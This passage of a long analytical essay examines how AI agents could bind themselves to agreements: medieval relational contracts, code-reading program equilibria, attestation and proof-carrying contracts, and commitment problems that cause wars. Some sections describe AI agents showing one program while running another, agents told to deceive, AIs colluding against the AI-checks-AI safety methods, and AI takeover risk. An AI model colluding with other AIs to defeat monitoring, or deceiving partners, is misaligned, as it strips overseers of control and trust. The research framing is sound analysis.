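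Arbel and colleagues expect humans to keep the vote and use it to tax A-corps, license them and bar them from critical sectors. This works only while elected governments can make A-corps obey. Assadi accepts that property rights would do little to protect humans from a single AI, or a closely coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy and no longer needed it. Assadi told AXRP that, largely because of this possibility, the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement would be roughly 5% to 10% even if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice as high if they did not.

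## Medieval traders and AI agents: agreements with no outside enforcer

A-corps would need courts to enforce their contracts. Agents without a court can still keep an agreement if each values the future relationship more than the gain from cheating now. Economists call such an agreement a relational contract. The best-known historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from North Africa, Sicily and Spain who traded across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Scholars disagree about how much these traders relied on courts.

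### Letters from a synagogue storeroom

A trader in Fustat (Old Cairo) could avoid a dangerous voyage by sending goods to a trader in Palermo, who would sell them for him. But this agent could report a lower price than he received and keep the difference. Almost everything we know about how the traders dealt with this problem comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left old papers that might contain the name of God. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 letters and other documents by these traders.

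The economist Avner Greif argued in 1989 and 1993 that the traders had formed a coalition. Its members hired each other as agents, and all refused to hire an agent who had cheated any member. If that agent later sent out goods of his own, other members could cheat him without damaging their reputations.

Greif's model, which *Enforcing Cooperation Among Medieval Merchants* (Harbord, 2006) sets out and revises, gives a reason why even a merchant who had lost nothing to a cheat would refuse to hire him. Suppose an agent can steal 10 in any season and values income next season at 0.9 of the same income now. Each season there is a 20% chance that his job ends for reasons unrelated to his conduct. An honest agent without a job has a 50% chance of finding one each season, while a known cheat never finds one. Neither earns anything while unemployed.

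In this case, a merchant must pay an honest agent at least 1.16 a season to make stealing unprofitable, and a known cheat at least 2.8. The cheat has less to lose by stealing, because his job may end soon even if he doesn't steal, and nobody else will hire him afterwards. Merchants therefore avoid him to save money. If jobs never ended by chance, both agents would need the same wage of 1, and merchants would have no reason to prefer the honest one.

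Greif's best evidence is a letter from Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. Abūn complained that a former associate was now ashamed to receive his letters, and wrote elsewhere that nobody would go into business with him. In another case, a merchant in Fustat accused his Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā, of keeping the proceeds of a sale. Yaḥyā reported that people who owed him money then refused to pay.

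### How much the courts did

Edwards and Ogilvie argued in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008) that the coalition never existed and that the traders relied heavily on the law. Gil had concluded that courts drew up the deeds for nearly all their partnerships. Traders took disputes to Jewish courts and sometimes to Muslim ones, and the Muslim authorities could send soldiers to make a debtor pay. One merchant had a court certify all the letters from his dead partner, in three copies, to prove the partner had owed him money.

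Edwards and Ogilvie also doubted that news travelled well enough for everyone to punish a cheat. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to their brother in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders often disputed accusations, and one entered a partnership despite having heard bad things about his partner. Some Maghribis also worked with Muslim agents, and the threat of exclusion from a Jewish coalition would not have deterred those agents.

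Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, replied that he had always acknowledged the courts, and that the issue was whether they could keep a distant agent honest when the merchant couldn't see what the agent did. By Greif's count, his critics' sources described only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. They also mentioned at most ten Muslim agents and partners, compared with at least 550 Maghribi ones. The merchant who accused Yaḥyā had appealed to the court several times without success before he threatened to tell Jewish communities "in east and west".

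The two sides also disagreed about one word in Abūn's letter. Edwards and Ogilvie thought that somebody had accused him in court, but Greif pointed out that the original word, *majlis*, could mean any gathering place. As for slow news, Greif argued that merchants only had to be able to ask about an agent before hiring him, not hear about every case of cheating.

In the later published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce agreements. They still deny that this web was exclusive or had a clearly defined membership. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, argues from about 200 letters that the web could support agreements without either feature. Traders within each port knew each other well, and a few links between ports could carry enough news to make a bad reputation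 damaging.

Bernstein also quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found no evidence that the community ever excluded a full merchant and thought reputation played only a minor part. Greif's reading of Abūn's case is probably better, since traders who had lost nothing avoided him because of what they had heard. But the traders could nearly always take disputes over debts and accounts to a court. Their example is therefore better evidence that reputation can help enforce agreements where a court can't check what happened than that it can replace courts.

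### When a promise enforces itself

The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 for how much the next round counts relative to this one, including the chance that there is a next round. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier again and again, and agree to cooperate until one of them defects and then to defect forever. If A cheats, it gets 3 instead of 2 in this round, a gain of 1. In every later round it gets 1 instead of 2, and those losses are worth

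δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ)

A therefore keeps the agreement if δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, or equivalently if δ is at least 1/2. At a discount factor of 0.9, A loses 9 in future rounds by cheating. At 0.4, A loses only about 0.67, so it cheats.

This works only if neither agent knows which round will be the last. If both know they will play exactly ten rounds, selfish agents defect in the tenth because they have no future cooperation to lose. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, since both will defect in the tenth whatever happens, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

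If an agent rarely meets the same partner, a wider group must be ready to punish it for cheating. Suppose A has a discount factor of 0.9 and deals with ten partners in turn. If A cheats one of them and only that partner responds, A loses 1 every tenth round. That loss is worth about 0.54 today, less than the 1 A gains by cheating. If all ten respond, the loss is again 9. But the other nine must first find out what A did and believe it, which is why Greif and his critics argue so much about the traders' letters.

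### How much a relational contract can promise

Many useful promises involve things that no court could judge, such as whether an employee did good work. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, point out that the two parties can often judge these things themselves, and can adapt to events that would have been impractical to describe in advance. A relational contract can therefore cover what a formal contract leaves out. But nobody will pay a bonus larger than the relationship is worth to them.

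If the interest rate is *r*, the contract can hold only if

largest bonus − smallest bonus ≤ (yearly value of the relationship − yearly value of the best alternative) / *r*

where both values are totals for the two parties together. A negative bonus is a payment from the worker to the employer. Suppose a relationship produces 12 a year, the best alternative produces 9, and the interest rate is 10%. The bonuses can differ by at most 3/0.1 = 30. If the alternative improves to 11, the limit falls to 10, and the relationship may fail even though it is still the better arrangement.

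Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, showed that the best contracts with no outside enforcer can often keep the same terms in every period. If the employer sees results but not effort, the best contract has just two levels of pay, set as far apart as possible because the gap between the largest and smallest payments is limited. When workers have private information about how burdensome they find the work, it may be best to ask everyone for the same inefficient level of effort.

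Baker and colleagues also found that the parties can make a promise easier to keep by changing who owns the equipment. Suppose a supplier uses a machine to make a part. A good part is worth 100 to the buyer and a bad one 60, and either is worth 40 to anyone else. To encourage good work, the buyer promises to pay 60 for a good part and 20 for a bad one.

If the buyer owns the machine, it also owns the part and can take it without paying. It saves 60 by breaking its promise on a good part and 20 on a bad one, a gap of 40. If the supplier owns the machine, either side can break the promise only by bargaining over the part. If they split the gains evenly, the price is 70 for a good part and 50 for a bad one. The supplier now gains by breaking the promise, by 10 on a good part and 30 on a bad one, a gap of only 20.

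Only the gap matters, because the parties can use a fixed yearly payment to offset a temptation that is always the same size. The relationship must therefore be worth at least 40 more than the alternative if the buyer owns the machine, but only 20 more if the supplier does. Whether a promise holds can thus depend on who owns the machine.

The supplier isn't always the better owner. Suppose the part's value to outsiders varies between 0 and 50. When outsiders value a good part at 0, the bargained price is 50, so the buyer gains 10 by not paying the promised 60. When they value a bad part at 50, the bargained price is 55, so the supplier gains 35 by refusing the promised 20. These gains from breaking the agreement total 45, compared with 40 if the buyer owns the machine. A merged agent would need no bonuses, because it would choose good work whenever the extra 40 was worth more than the effort.

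### An experiment with people

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, tested whether people form such relationships when nobody enforces their agreements. Seven employers and ten workers traded for 15 rounds. Employers offered a wage and asked for a level of effort from 1 to 10. Each unit of effort earned the employer 10 points, and the highest level cost the worker 18 points.

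In one version, the experimenters made workers deliver the effort they had agreed to. In another, workers could take the wage and do as little as they liked, but everyone kept their identification number from round to round, so employers could return to a worker they trusted. A third version was the same as the second, except that the numbers changed every round, so nobody could recognise anyone.

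Average effort was about 7 when people kept the same numbers and just over 3 when the numbers changed. Employers who could recognise workers mostly made private offers to those who had served them well, shared the gains fairly equally with them, and dropped those who slacked off. When the experimenters enforced agreements, most trades were one-off deals and people cared little who their partner was.

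This is good evidence that being able to recognise a partner can replace much of the need for an enforcer. The evidence is weaker for strictly selfish agents. Everyone knew that the game would last 15 rounds, so selfish workers should have reasoned backwards from the last round and done as little as possible throughout. Some participants probably cared about fairness, which gave even selfish workers a reason to behave well until near the end.

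### Reset, copying and renaming

AI agents may have much less reason than medieval merchants to care about the future. Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and cares only about what happens before its next reset. If it has a 50% chance of being reset after each round, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is below the threshold of 1/2, so it cheats. It would keep the agreement if the chance of a reset were below about 44%.

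An agent's incentive to keep an agreement also depends on whether its partner will be reset. If A and B each have an independent 30% chance of a reset, and either reset ends the relationship, there is only a 49% chance that both will be there for the next round. This lowers the effective discount factor to about 0.44, so the agreement fails even though neither agent is very likely to be reset.

More frequent trading can compensate for agents' short lives. If an agent has a 50% chance of being reset each day but trades every hour, the chance of a reset between trades is only about 3%. This helps only if the agents split their business into small deals. An agent that can cheat on a whole day's business at once has as much reason to cheat as if it traded once a day.

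A reset also matters less if the agent counts its successor's gains as its own. GPT 5.6 Sol was more willing to give way to a "continuation" than to a "fork", so an agent like it might keep or break a long agreement depending on whether it sees the next instance as a continuation or a fork. A copy that cares only about its own run has little reason to protect the reputation of the A-corp it works for.

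The traders would have found it hard to come back under another name. Greif lists what identified a Maghribi, including names, birthplaces and where relatives lived, and Abūn signed his letter with a name that pointed to his home city. Software has no such ties, and Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, note that AI systems are easy to duplicate. They warn that difficulty forming trust or reputation could prevent agents from reaching deals that would benefit them all.

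One defence is to make every newcomer earn trust. Suppose established agents defect against any new name for its first two rounds. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that cheats and returns under a new name gains 1 and then loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so cheating leaves it worse off. But honest newcomers face the same two rounds of defection, because nobody can tell them apart from cheats. A registry that gave each agent one lasting identity would spare them this.

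Copies create a further problem when partners can't tell which copy cheated. If a hundred self-interested copies share a name and their partners punish one at random, the guilty copy has only a 1% chance of being punished. If the partners punish all of them, one copy's cheating can end cooperation for the other 99.

Software could also give AI agents a large advantage over the traders by recording their actions and checking the records quickly. Suppose A can cheat for *n* rounds before B notices. A gains 1 in each of those rounds and loses 1 in every later one, so it stays honest only if δⁿ is at least 1/2. At a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the agreement survives if B notices within six rounds but not if it takes seven. Records that neither agent can alter would also help settle disputes over whether one of them cheated.

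The CoopEval results already suggested that language models respond to the prospect of future interaction only roughly as this theory predicts. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with different chances that each match would end. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models stayed very cooperative even when this greatly lowered their scores. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to resume cooperation after a defection. The discount factor determines when a selfish agent would do better by cheating, but these models often followed their own habits.

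### Why harsh punishments may fail

The threat to defect forever deters cheating only if the agents can't renegotiate. Once A has cheated, carrying out the threat gives each agent 1 per round, so both would prefer to go back to cooperating and getting 2. If A expects B to agree to a fresh start, A gains 1 by cheating and loses nothing later.

Harbord found a related problem in Greif's account. Suppose each merchant can observe only his own agents, and replacing an agent costs something. A merchant whose agent has cheated him would rather keep the agent than pay to find another. Agents can foresee this, so they all cheat. Harbord's solution is based on the practice described in the letters. Traders refused to deal with a cheat until he had compensated his victim, and then took him back.

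The same idea works in the Prisoner's Dilemma. After A cheats, it has to cooperate for one round while B defects, and then both return to cooperating. A gets 0 in that round instead of 2, which is enough to offset its earlier gain of 1 if the discount factor δ is at least 1/2. A also accepts the punishment at that discount factor, because refusing would gain it 1 now but postpone the punishment, so it would lose 2 in the next round. The threshold is no higher than with permanent punishment, and B now has a reason to carry out the threat because it gets 3 during the punishment.

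Compensation also does less damage than permanent punishment when an honest agent wrongly appears to have cheated. If the chance of this is 2% per round and the punishment is permanent, only about 36% of honest agents will still be trading after 50 rounds. With compensation, they can pay and continue. But Edwards and Ogilvie point out that a merchant who expects to be paid has a reason to invent accusations. Harbord suggests that the traders discouraged this by allowing agents to cheat any merchant who was himself accused of cheating.

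A merged agent with equal weights has nobody to cheat, so it needs no punishments and would choose mutual cooperation even in a round it knew would be its last.

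## Agents that can read each other's code

The medieval traders could rely on reputation because they expected to keep trading. Software agents might be able to bind themselves to an agreement even if they will deal with each other only once and no court will enforce it. Each agent submits a program that acts for it, and each program can read the other before choosing a move.

### Cooperating with a copy

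Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined players who send their programs to a shared computer, which can compare the programs' text as well as run them. Each player can therefore submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Suppose A and B, playing the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text matches its own and defects otherwise. Both cooperate and get 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Defecting no longer benefits A because B's move now depends on what A submits. A therefore has no reason to change its program, and neither does B. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

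Two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium, and so are many unequal deals. Tennenholtz proved that programs can support any outcome the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, even at random, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, which is 1 in this game. For example, both could submit the same program, under which B always cooperates and A cooperates only 60% of the time. A would then get 2.4 on average and B 1.2. B would accept this because it would get at most 1 by submitting any other program.

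Reading each other's code can therefore solve the enforcement problem, but the agents still have to bargain. If A submits a program that favours A and B submits one that favours B, the texts differ and both agents defect. Hammond and colleagues warn that credible commitments can also enable extortion and brinkmanship.

The rule is also fragile, since an extra space or a renamed variable makes both programs defect. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, give an example in which the programs would naturally differ. Two charitable funds, each run by an AI, have $10,000 each to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent on global warming at 2 and a dollar spent cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. If both give to global warming, each gets 40,000 units of utility. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If only one gives to global warming, it gets 20,000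 and the other gets 50,000. Subtracting 20,000 from each figure and dividing by 10,000 gives the payoffs of our Prisoner's Dilemma. But the funds work on different causes, so their AIs may need different code, and a test for identical text would keep them from cooperating.

### Cooperating after a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) described a program that searches for a proof instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the proof system never proves anything false, no opponent can exploit this program, and the most an opponent can get is 2, by cooperating.

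It is less obvious what happens when two of these programs meet, because each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with a copy of itself. If a proof of P exists, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can follow this reasoning too, so it can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem says that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself. With □ for "it is provable that", this is

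□(□P → P) → □P

So a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. Programs with different wording can cooperate in the same way.

Real programs can't search forever, but Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that the result still holds if the programs consider only proofs up to some length, provided the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this theory in the proof checker Lean.

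Proofs are much harder to find when the other program is long or written to confuse the reader. No general method can work out what every possible program will do. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers did not use the code and played at random.

### Cooperating after a simulation

An agent's program could run the other agent's program and copy its move, instead of proving anything about it. But if both programs do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's again, and they never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise running the other program and copying its move. If both agents use this program with ε at 1%, the chain ends after about 100 runs on average.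 The last program cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it.

Suppose B submits this program and A submits one that cooperates with probability *x*. B's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*x*, and A's average payoff is

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*x*

A's expected payoff rises with *x* as long as ε is below one half, so A does best by always cooperating. When ε is 1%, A gets an average of 2 by always cooperating and 1.02 by always defecting.

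This method also works on programs that are hard to interpret, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out, because B only has to run A's program. But with three players, the number of simulations can grow exponentially. If each program runs both of the others, each run starts 1.98 new ones on average, so the tenth step has more than 900 runs on average. The method also fails if a program can tell a simulation from the real game, since it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

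### Language models that read and write strategies

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tested whether language models can understand such programs. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini did best, answering about 88% correctly. It still got 84% right after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

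That would be accurate enough to support cooperation in our game. Suppose B predicts A's move correctly with probability *q* and copies the move it predicts. A gets 2*q* on average by cooperating and 3 − 2*q* by defecting, so cooperating is better if *q* is above three quarters. At 88%, A gets 1.76 by cooperating and 1.24 by defecting. But the strategies came from a public library and weren't written to mislead a reader. Predictions could be much less accurate for an agent trying to hide its plans.

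Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs that received the opponent's code as an input. Two programs played ten rounds, then each side saw the other's program and wrote a new one. This repeated until each side had written ten programs. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents, but did not score much more than them.

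The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first set of rounds and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they moved towards simple rules such as copying the partner's last move. Cooperation therefore seems to have depended mostly on repeated play, so the experiment is only weak evidence that agents would bind themselves as Tennenholtz proposed. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated competition between the three types, a cooperative population and a deceptive one were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

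A language model can also read its partner's program and write its own in response. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with o4-mini in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. In three simple games where both players receive the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best outcome. In a harder game, where two players had to collect food together, the results were unstable and got worse towards the end. Neither player could gain by cheating, so these games tested whether the model understood its partner's code, not whether reading it could prevent betrayal.

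Glass wrote the strategies in ordinary English instead of code. One player has 60 and either shares it equally with the other or keeps it all. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and decided what the strategy of the player with the 60 required. Each of the nine strategies played against all nine, including itself, in both roles. The winner, called Mirror, shared only with strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came second to last, and the one that always kept everything came last. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with more than 96% of Opus's decisions.

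When Mirror meets itself, its text is consistent with both sharing and taking, and Opus chose sharing. The programs that search for proofs are certain to cooperate with copies of themselves, but whether two copies of Mirror cooperate depends on the judge's inclination. The payoffs also favoured cooperation, because Glass assumed that extra money matters less to a player that already has some, so receiving one share made up for giving away about five. No player could show one strategy and follow another, because the judge carried out every strategy faithfully.

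### Reading a trained network

Most advanced AI agents are neural networks, which are much harder to read than a short program because their behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. Lin and colleagues point out that rearranging a network's internal units changes the order of these numbers without changing what the network does, so comparing two networks number by number reveals little. A network that takes another's numbers as input also has to be very large, which makes it harder for the other network to read.

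The 2023 forum post *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* compares AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. It adds that safely testing another AI by running a copy would be as hard for AIs as it is for humans.

Agents may be able to cooperate without understanding each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that get only partial information about their opponent, like what an agent might learn by questioning another agent or knowing which company made it. In their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, more information made more cooperation possible, and more of that cooperation survived competition. They see this as partly a danger, because some safety methods rely on one AI to check another, and the two might collude.

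A network could also hand a particular decision to a short program that both sides can read. The network's own goals then matter less, provided that it can't act outside the program. Tennenholtz's shared computer doesn't guarantee this, because it works out which move each program selects but doesn't necessarily have the power to carry out that move.

### Showing one program and running another

An agent might show a cooperative program and run a different one. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a way to detect this, in which the agent declares which model it uses and an inspector later reruns that model with the same input and random seed. The outputs of two different models match on only about 6% of characters, so a few checks will almost certainly expose a substitute. But the checks happen after the agent has acted, and confirming which model an agent uses doesn't show what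 that model will do next.

Secure hardware can help earlier, through remote attestation, in which a machine gives outsiders evidence of the software it is running. *Conditional Recall* (2025) suggests using this to ensure that agents follow an agreed procedure, since they could otherwise keep hidden copies of information they had promised to forget. Attestation covers only the software inside that machine, so the program that B checked doesn't bind A if A can spend the same money from another computer.

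Code can also change after the other side has read it. If A can replace its program just before the move, it will show B a cooperative program and then defect. Tennenholtz's players can't do this because both submit their programs before either one runs. A year-long commitment would need something to block changes for the whole year, and that might also block repairs that both sides wanted.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes it unnecessary to read the agent's code. The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which both parties check by remote attestation before they sign. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract, and the Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails.

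In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI to spend up to €2,000 on a trip, using only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The AI tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The AI then asks for a rating, but the hotel gets a 5, so the AI still can't book it. The Airlock also holds the agency's €300 fee and releases it once the AI proves that the job is done, so neither side can cheat the other on payment.

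Ciliberto and colleagues proved that the terms hold even if the agent is hostile. The parties still have to trust the Airlock and its descriptions of what each action does in the world. The Airlock can protect only what the parties put under its control, and it enforces a badly written contract as strictly as a good one.

### New agents and old ones

Dai expected two AIs to find it much easier to check a successor they build together than to prove what code an existing AI is running. An existing AI could get the same advantage by rebuilding itself while the other watches and then transferring its assets to the new version. That involves much of the work of a merger, but the new version can keep the old one's goals and add only the commitment. A selfish agent might accept this if it sees the new version as a continuation of itself.

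A reply to the 2023 forum post argues the opposite, that sufficiently intelligent AIs will see how much they can gain by coordinating and will learn to understand each other's networks. They may well get better at this, but they may also get better at hiding things, so greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make inspection easier.

Dai's argument is strongest when the builders can write the new agent in a form that is easy to check. If they have to train a neural network instead, both sides can watch the whole training process and still not know what goals the network has learned. A short program that controls a particular asset is much easier to check, whether it is new or old, so using such programs is a more realistic way for AIs to bind themselves than reading each other's minds.

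### How close this comes to a merger

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that can read each other's programs can each get a payoff of 2, as they would from a merger with equal weights, and keep control of everything the programs don't cover. But if the programs cover only cooperating and defecting, they can't stop A from later taking a new action that hurts B more than it helps A, whereas a merged agent wouldn't take it.

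Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents could help with incomplete contracts by making commitments that depend on complex conditions. For instance, A and B could have their programs block any action that harms one of them more than it benefits the other. To apply this rule to unforeseen situations, the programs would need a way to calculate how much any outcome is worth to each agent and how to weigh the two values. They would then contain the same weighted sum that a merged agent pursues, so A and B would in effect have merged for every decision they left to the programs.

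## When one party grows stronger: bargains under shifting power

Contracts, shareholdings and programs that read each other bind two agents only while neither is strong enough to override them. Suppose A is growing stronger and will soon be able to ignore its deal with B. If B foresees this, it may do better to attack now, while it still has the advantage. Both would gain if A could credibly promise to stay generous, but it can't. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit everyone but fails because a party cannot bind its future self to keep it. Political scientists developed the theory to explain wars between states.

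### Why a declining party may fight

War destroys things, so there should always be some division that both sides prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states might still fail to agree on one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal.

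Japan's war with Russia in 1904 illustrates the problem of private information. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chance of winning at about half, while Russian leaders expected to win easily and refused to compromise. Japan had better intelligence about both sides' forces, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

A commitment problem can cause a war even if neither side has any secrets. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears being attacked later. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but Germany couldn't have trusted that promise, because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder there. Fearon argues that this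 fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War by itself.

### How large a shift breaks the peace

Suppose A and B share a resource that yields 1 per period forever. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. If they fight, the winner takes the resource permanently, but fighting destroys a tenth of its value and leaves 9. A would win today with probability 0.3. From the next period on, it would win with probability *q*.

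1. If B fights today, it expects 0.7 × 9 = 6.3.
2. If B keeps the peace, the most A can give it today is the whole of this period's yield, which is 1.
3. From the next period on, B could get 9(1 − *q*) by fighting. If A sets the terms by then, it will offer B exactly that and no more. This is worth 0.9 × 9(1 − *q*) = 8.1(1 − *q*) today.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 8.1(1 − *q*) to B, which is less than 6.3 if *q* is above about 0.35.

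So a rise of only five percentage points in A's chance of winning can start a war, even if A hands over everything it can today. A loses too, because it expects 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 from the war and could have kept 3.7 by giving B 6.3.

The threshold depends on who sets the later terms. Fighting destroys 1 of the 10, and the steps above assume that A keeps everything saved by avoiding a fight. If B can make the final offer instead, A will accept anything worth at least the 9*q* it could get by fighting, and B keeps the rest. Peace is then worth up to 10 − 8.1*q* to B today, and peace fails only if *q* is above about 0.46.

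| A's chance of winning next period | Most B can get from peace if A sets later terms | Most B can get from peace if B sets later terms | B's payoff from fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 6.35 | 7.25 | 6.3 |
| 0.36 | 6.18 | 7.08 | 6.3 |
| 0.40 | 5.86 | 6.76 | 6.3 |
| 0.46 | 5.37 | 6.27 | 6.3 |
| 0.60 | 4.24 | 5.14 | 6.3 |

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition that matches the higher threshold. Write *M*(A) and *M*(B) for what each party can get by fighting today, *M*′(A) for what A can get by fighting next period, and *V* for the value of the whole stream. Peace is bound to fail if

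0.9 × *M*′(A) − *M*(A) > *V* − *M*(A) − *M*(B)

The left side measures how much A's power grows in one period, and the right side is what the two save by not fighting. In the example, the inequality becomes 8.1*q* − 2.7 > 1.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning jumps from 0.3 to 0.6 in one period, war follows whoever sets the terms. But if it rises by 0.03 per period for ten periods, B never has a reason to fight, even if A sets the terms every time, because A can compensate B for each small loss of power out of that period's yield. In the first period, A has to give B about 0.87 of the yield.

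More frequent bargaining doesn't remove this limit. Suppose A's chance rises by 0.06 per period, and the two start meeting twice per period. A's chance then rises by only 0.03 between meetings, but the yield between meetings also falls, to about 0.51. B can get at most about 6.23 from peace, still less than the 6.3 it gets by fighting.

### Other bargains that fail for lack of commitment

Some things can't be divided, such as the computer with room for only one of two identical programs. Even then, Powell points out, both programs would do better with a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as it would have in a fight but destroyed nothing. But the loser may refuse to accept the result, as with the coin toss before a merger.

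An advantage from attacking first can also make every division unstable. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, but whoever strikes first wins 60% of the time. Each can then expect 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 of the resource by attacking, and no division gives both of them that much. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again doesn't deter them, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate. The punishments that support relational contracts fail for the same reason among agents that can delete each other.

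Even when power is stable, peace can fail if deterrence costs too much. Suppose A and B together spend 0.15 per period on deterring each other. Peace then leaves them 0.85 per period to share, or 8.5 in total, while a war leaves the winner with 9 and no one to deter. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

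A party made up of several selfish agents may also fight when a unified one would not. Suppose A is a coalition, and the group in charge takes 80% of whatever A gets. It has a 50% chance of staying in charge if there is peace, and a 90% chance if A wins a war. A and B are evenly matched, and B offers A half the resource. The group in charge can expect 0.25 from accepting:

0.5 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.25

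If it fights, it can expect about 0.33:

0.5 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.33

The group therefore chooses war, although A as a whole would get 0.5 from peace and only 0.45 from war. The rest of the coalition would pay the group to keep the peace, but can't commit to paying once the group has lost power. Powell notes that this war wouldn't happen if each side were a single actor. A merged agent is a single actor, unlike a firm or an alliance.

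### Contracts that change when power changes

The parties can sometimes avoid a breakdown by adjusting the terms as they go. Economists study this in contracts with limited commitment, which either party can leave at any time. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall (1988) analysed a firm and a worker who would like a steady wage, though either can return to a labour market where the wage fluctuates. In the best contract, the wage stays the same until one of them would rather leave, and then changes by just enough to keep that party. Narayana Kocherlakota (1996) studied two people with uncertain incomes who insure each other in the same way, so whoever has a good year must keep enough of that year's income to want to stay.

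The same rule works for A and B if each change in power comes as a surprise and both expect it to last. By fighting, A can expect a share of the resource equal to 0.9 times its chance of winning, so it needs at least that share to stay. The same goes for B. If A's chance of winning is 0.3, any share for A between 0.27 and 0.37 keeps both in the deal. Suppose they agree on 0.32.

| A's chance of winning | Shares for A that keep both in the deal | A's share |
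|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 0.35 | 0.315 to 0.415 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.405 to 0.505 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 to 0.37 | 0.37 |

In the table, A and B don't change A's share when A's chance rises slightly to 0.35. When that chance reaches 0.5, A would leave if its share stayed at 0.32, so they raise the share to 0.45, the lowest that keeps A. At the end, A is exactly as strong as it was at the start but has a larger share, because B could only bring that share down to the most B will tolerate.

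A merged agent with fixed weights would keep the original division, since neither founder has an outside option any more. The weights in Critch's machine change with the accuracy of the founders' forecasts, as the founders agreed beforehand. Under limited commitment, the weights change in response to threats to leave. Parties that dislike risk would prefer the fixed division when they sign, because it insures them against becoming the weaker one. Separate agents can only partly insure each other against this.

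This kind of contract also can't prevent the war in the worked example. There, B sees the change coming and can act before it happens, and the most A can give up today isn't enough to make B wait.

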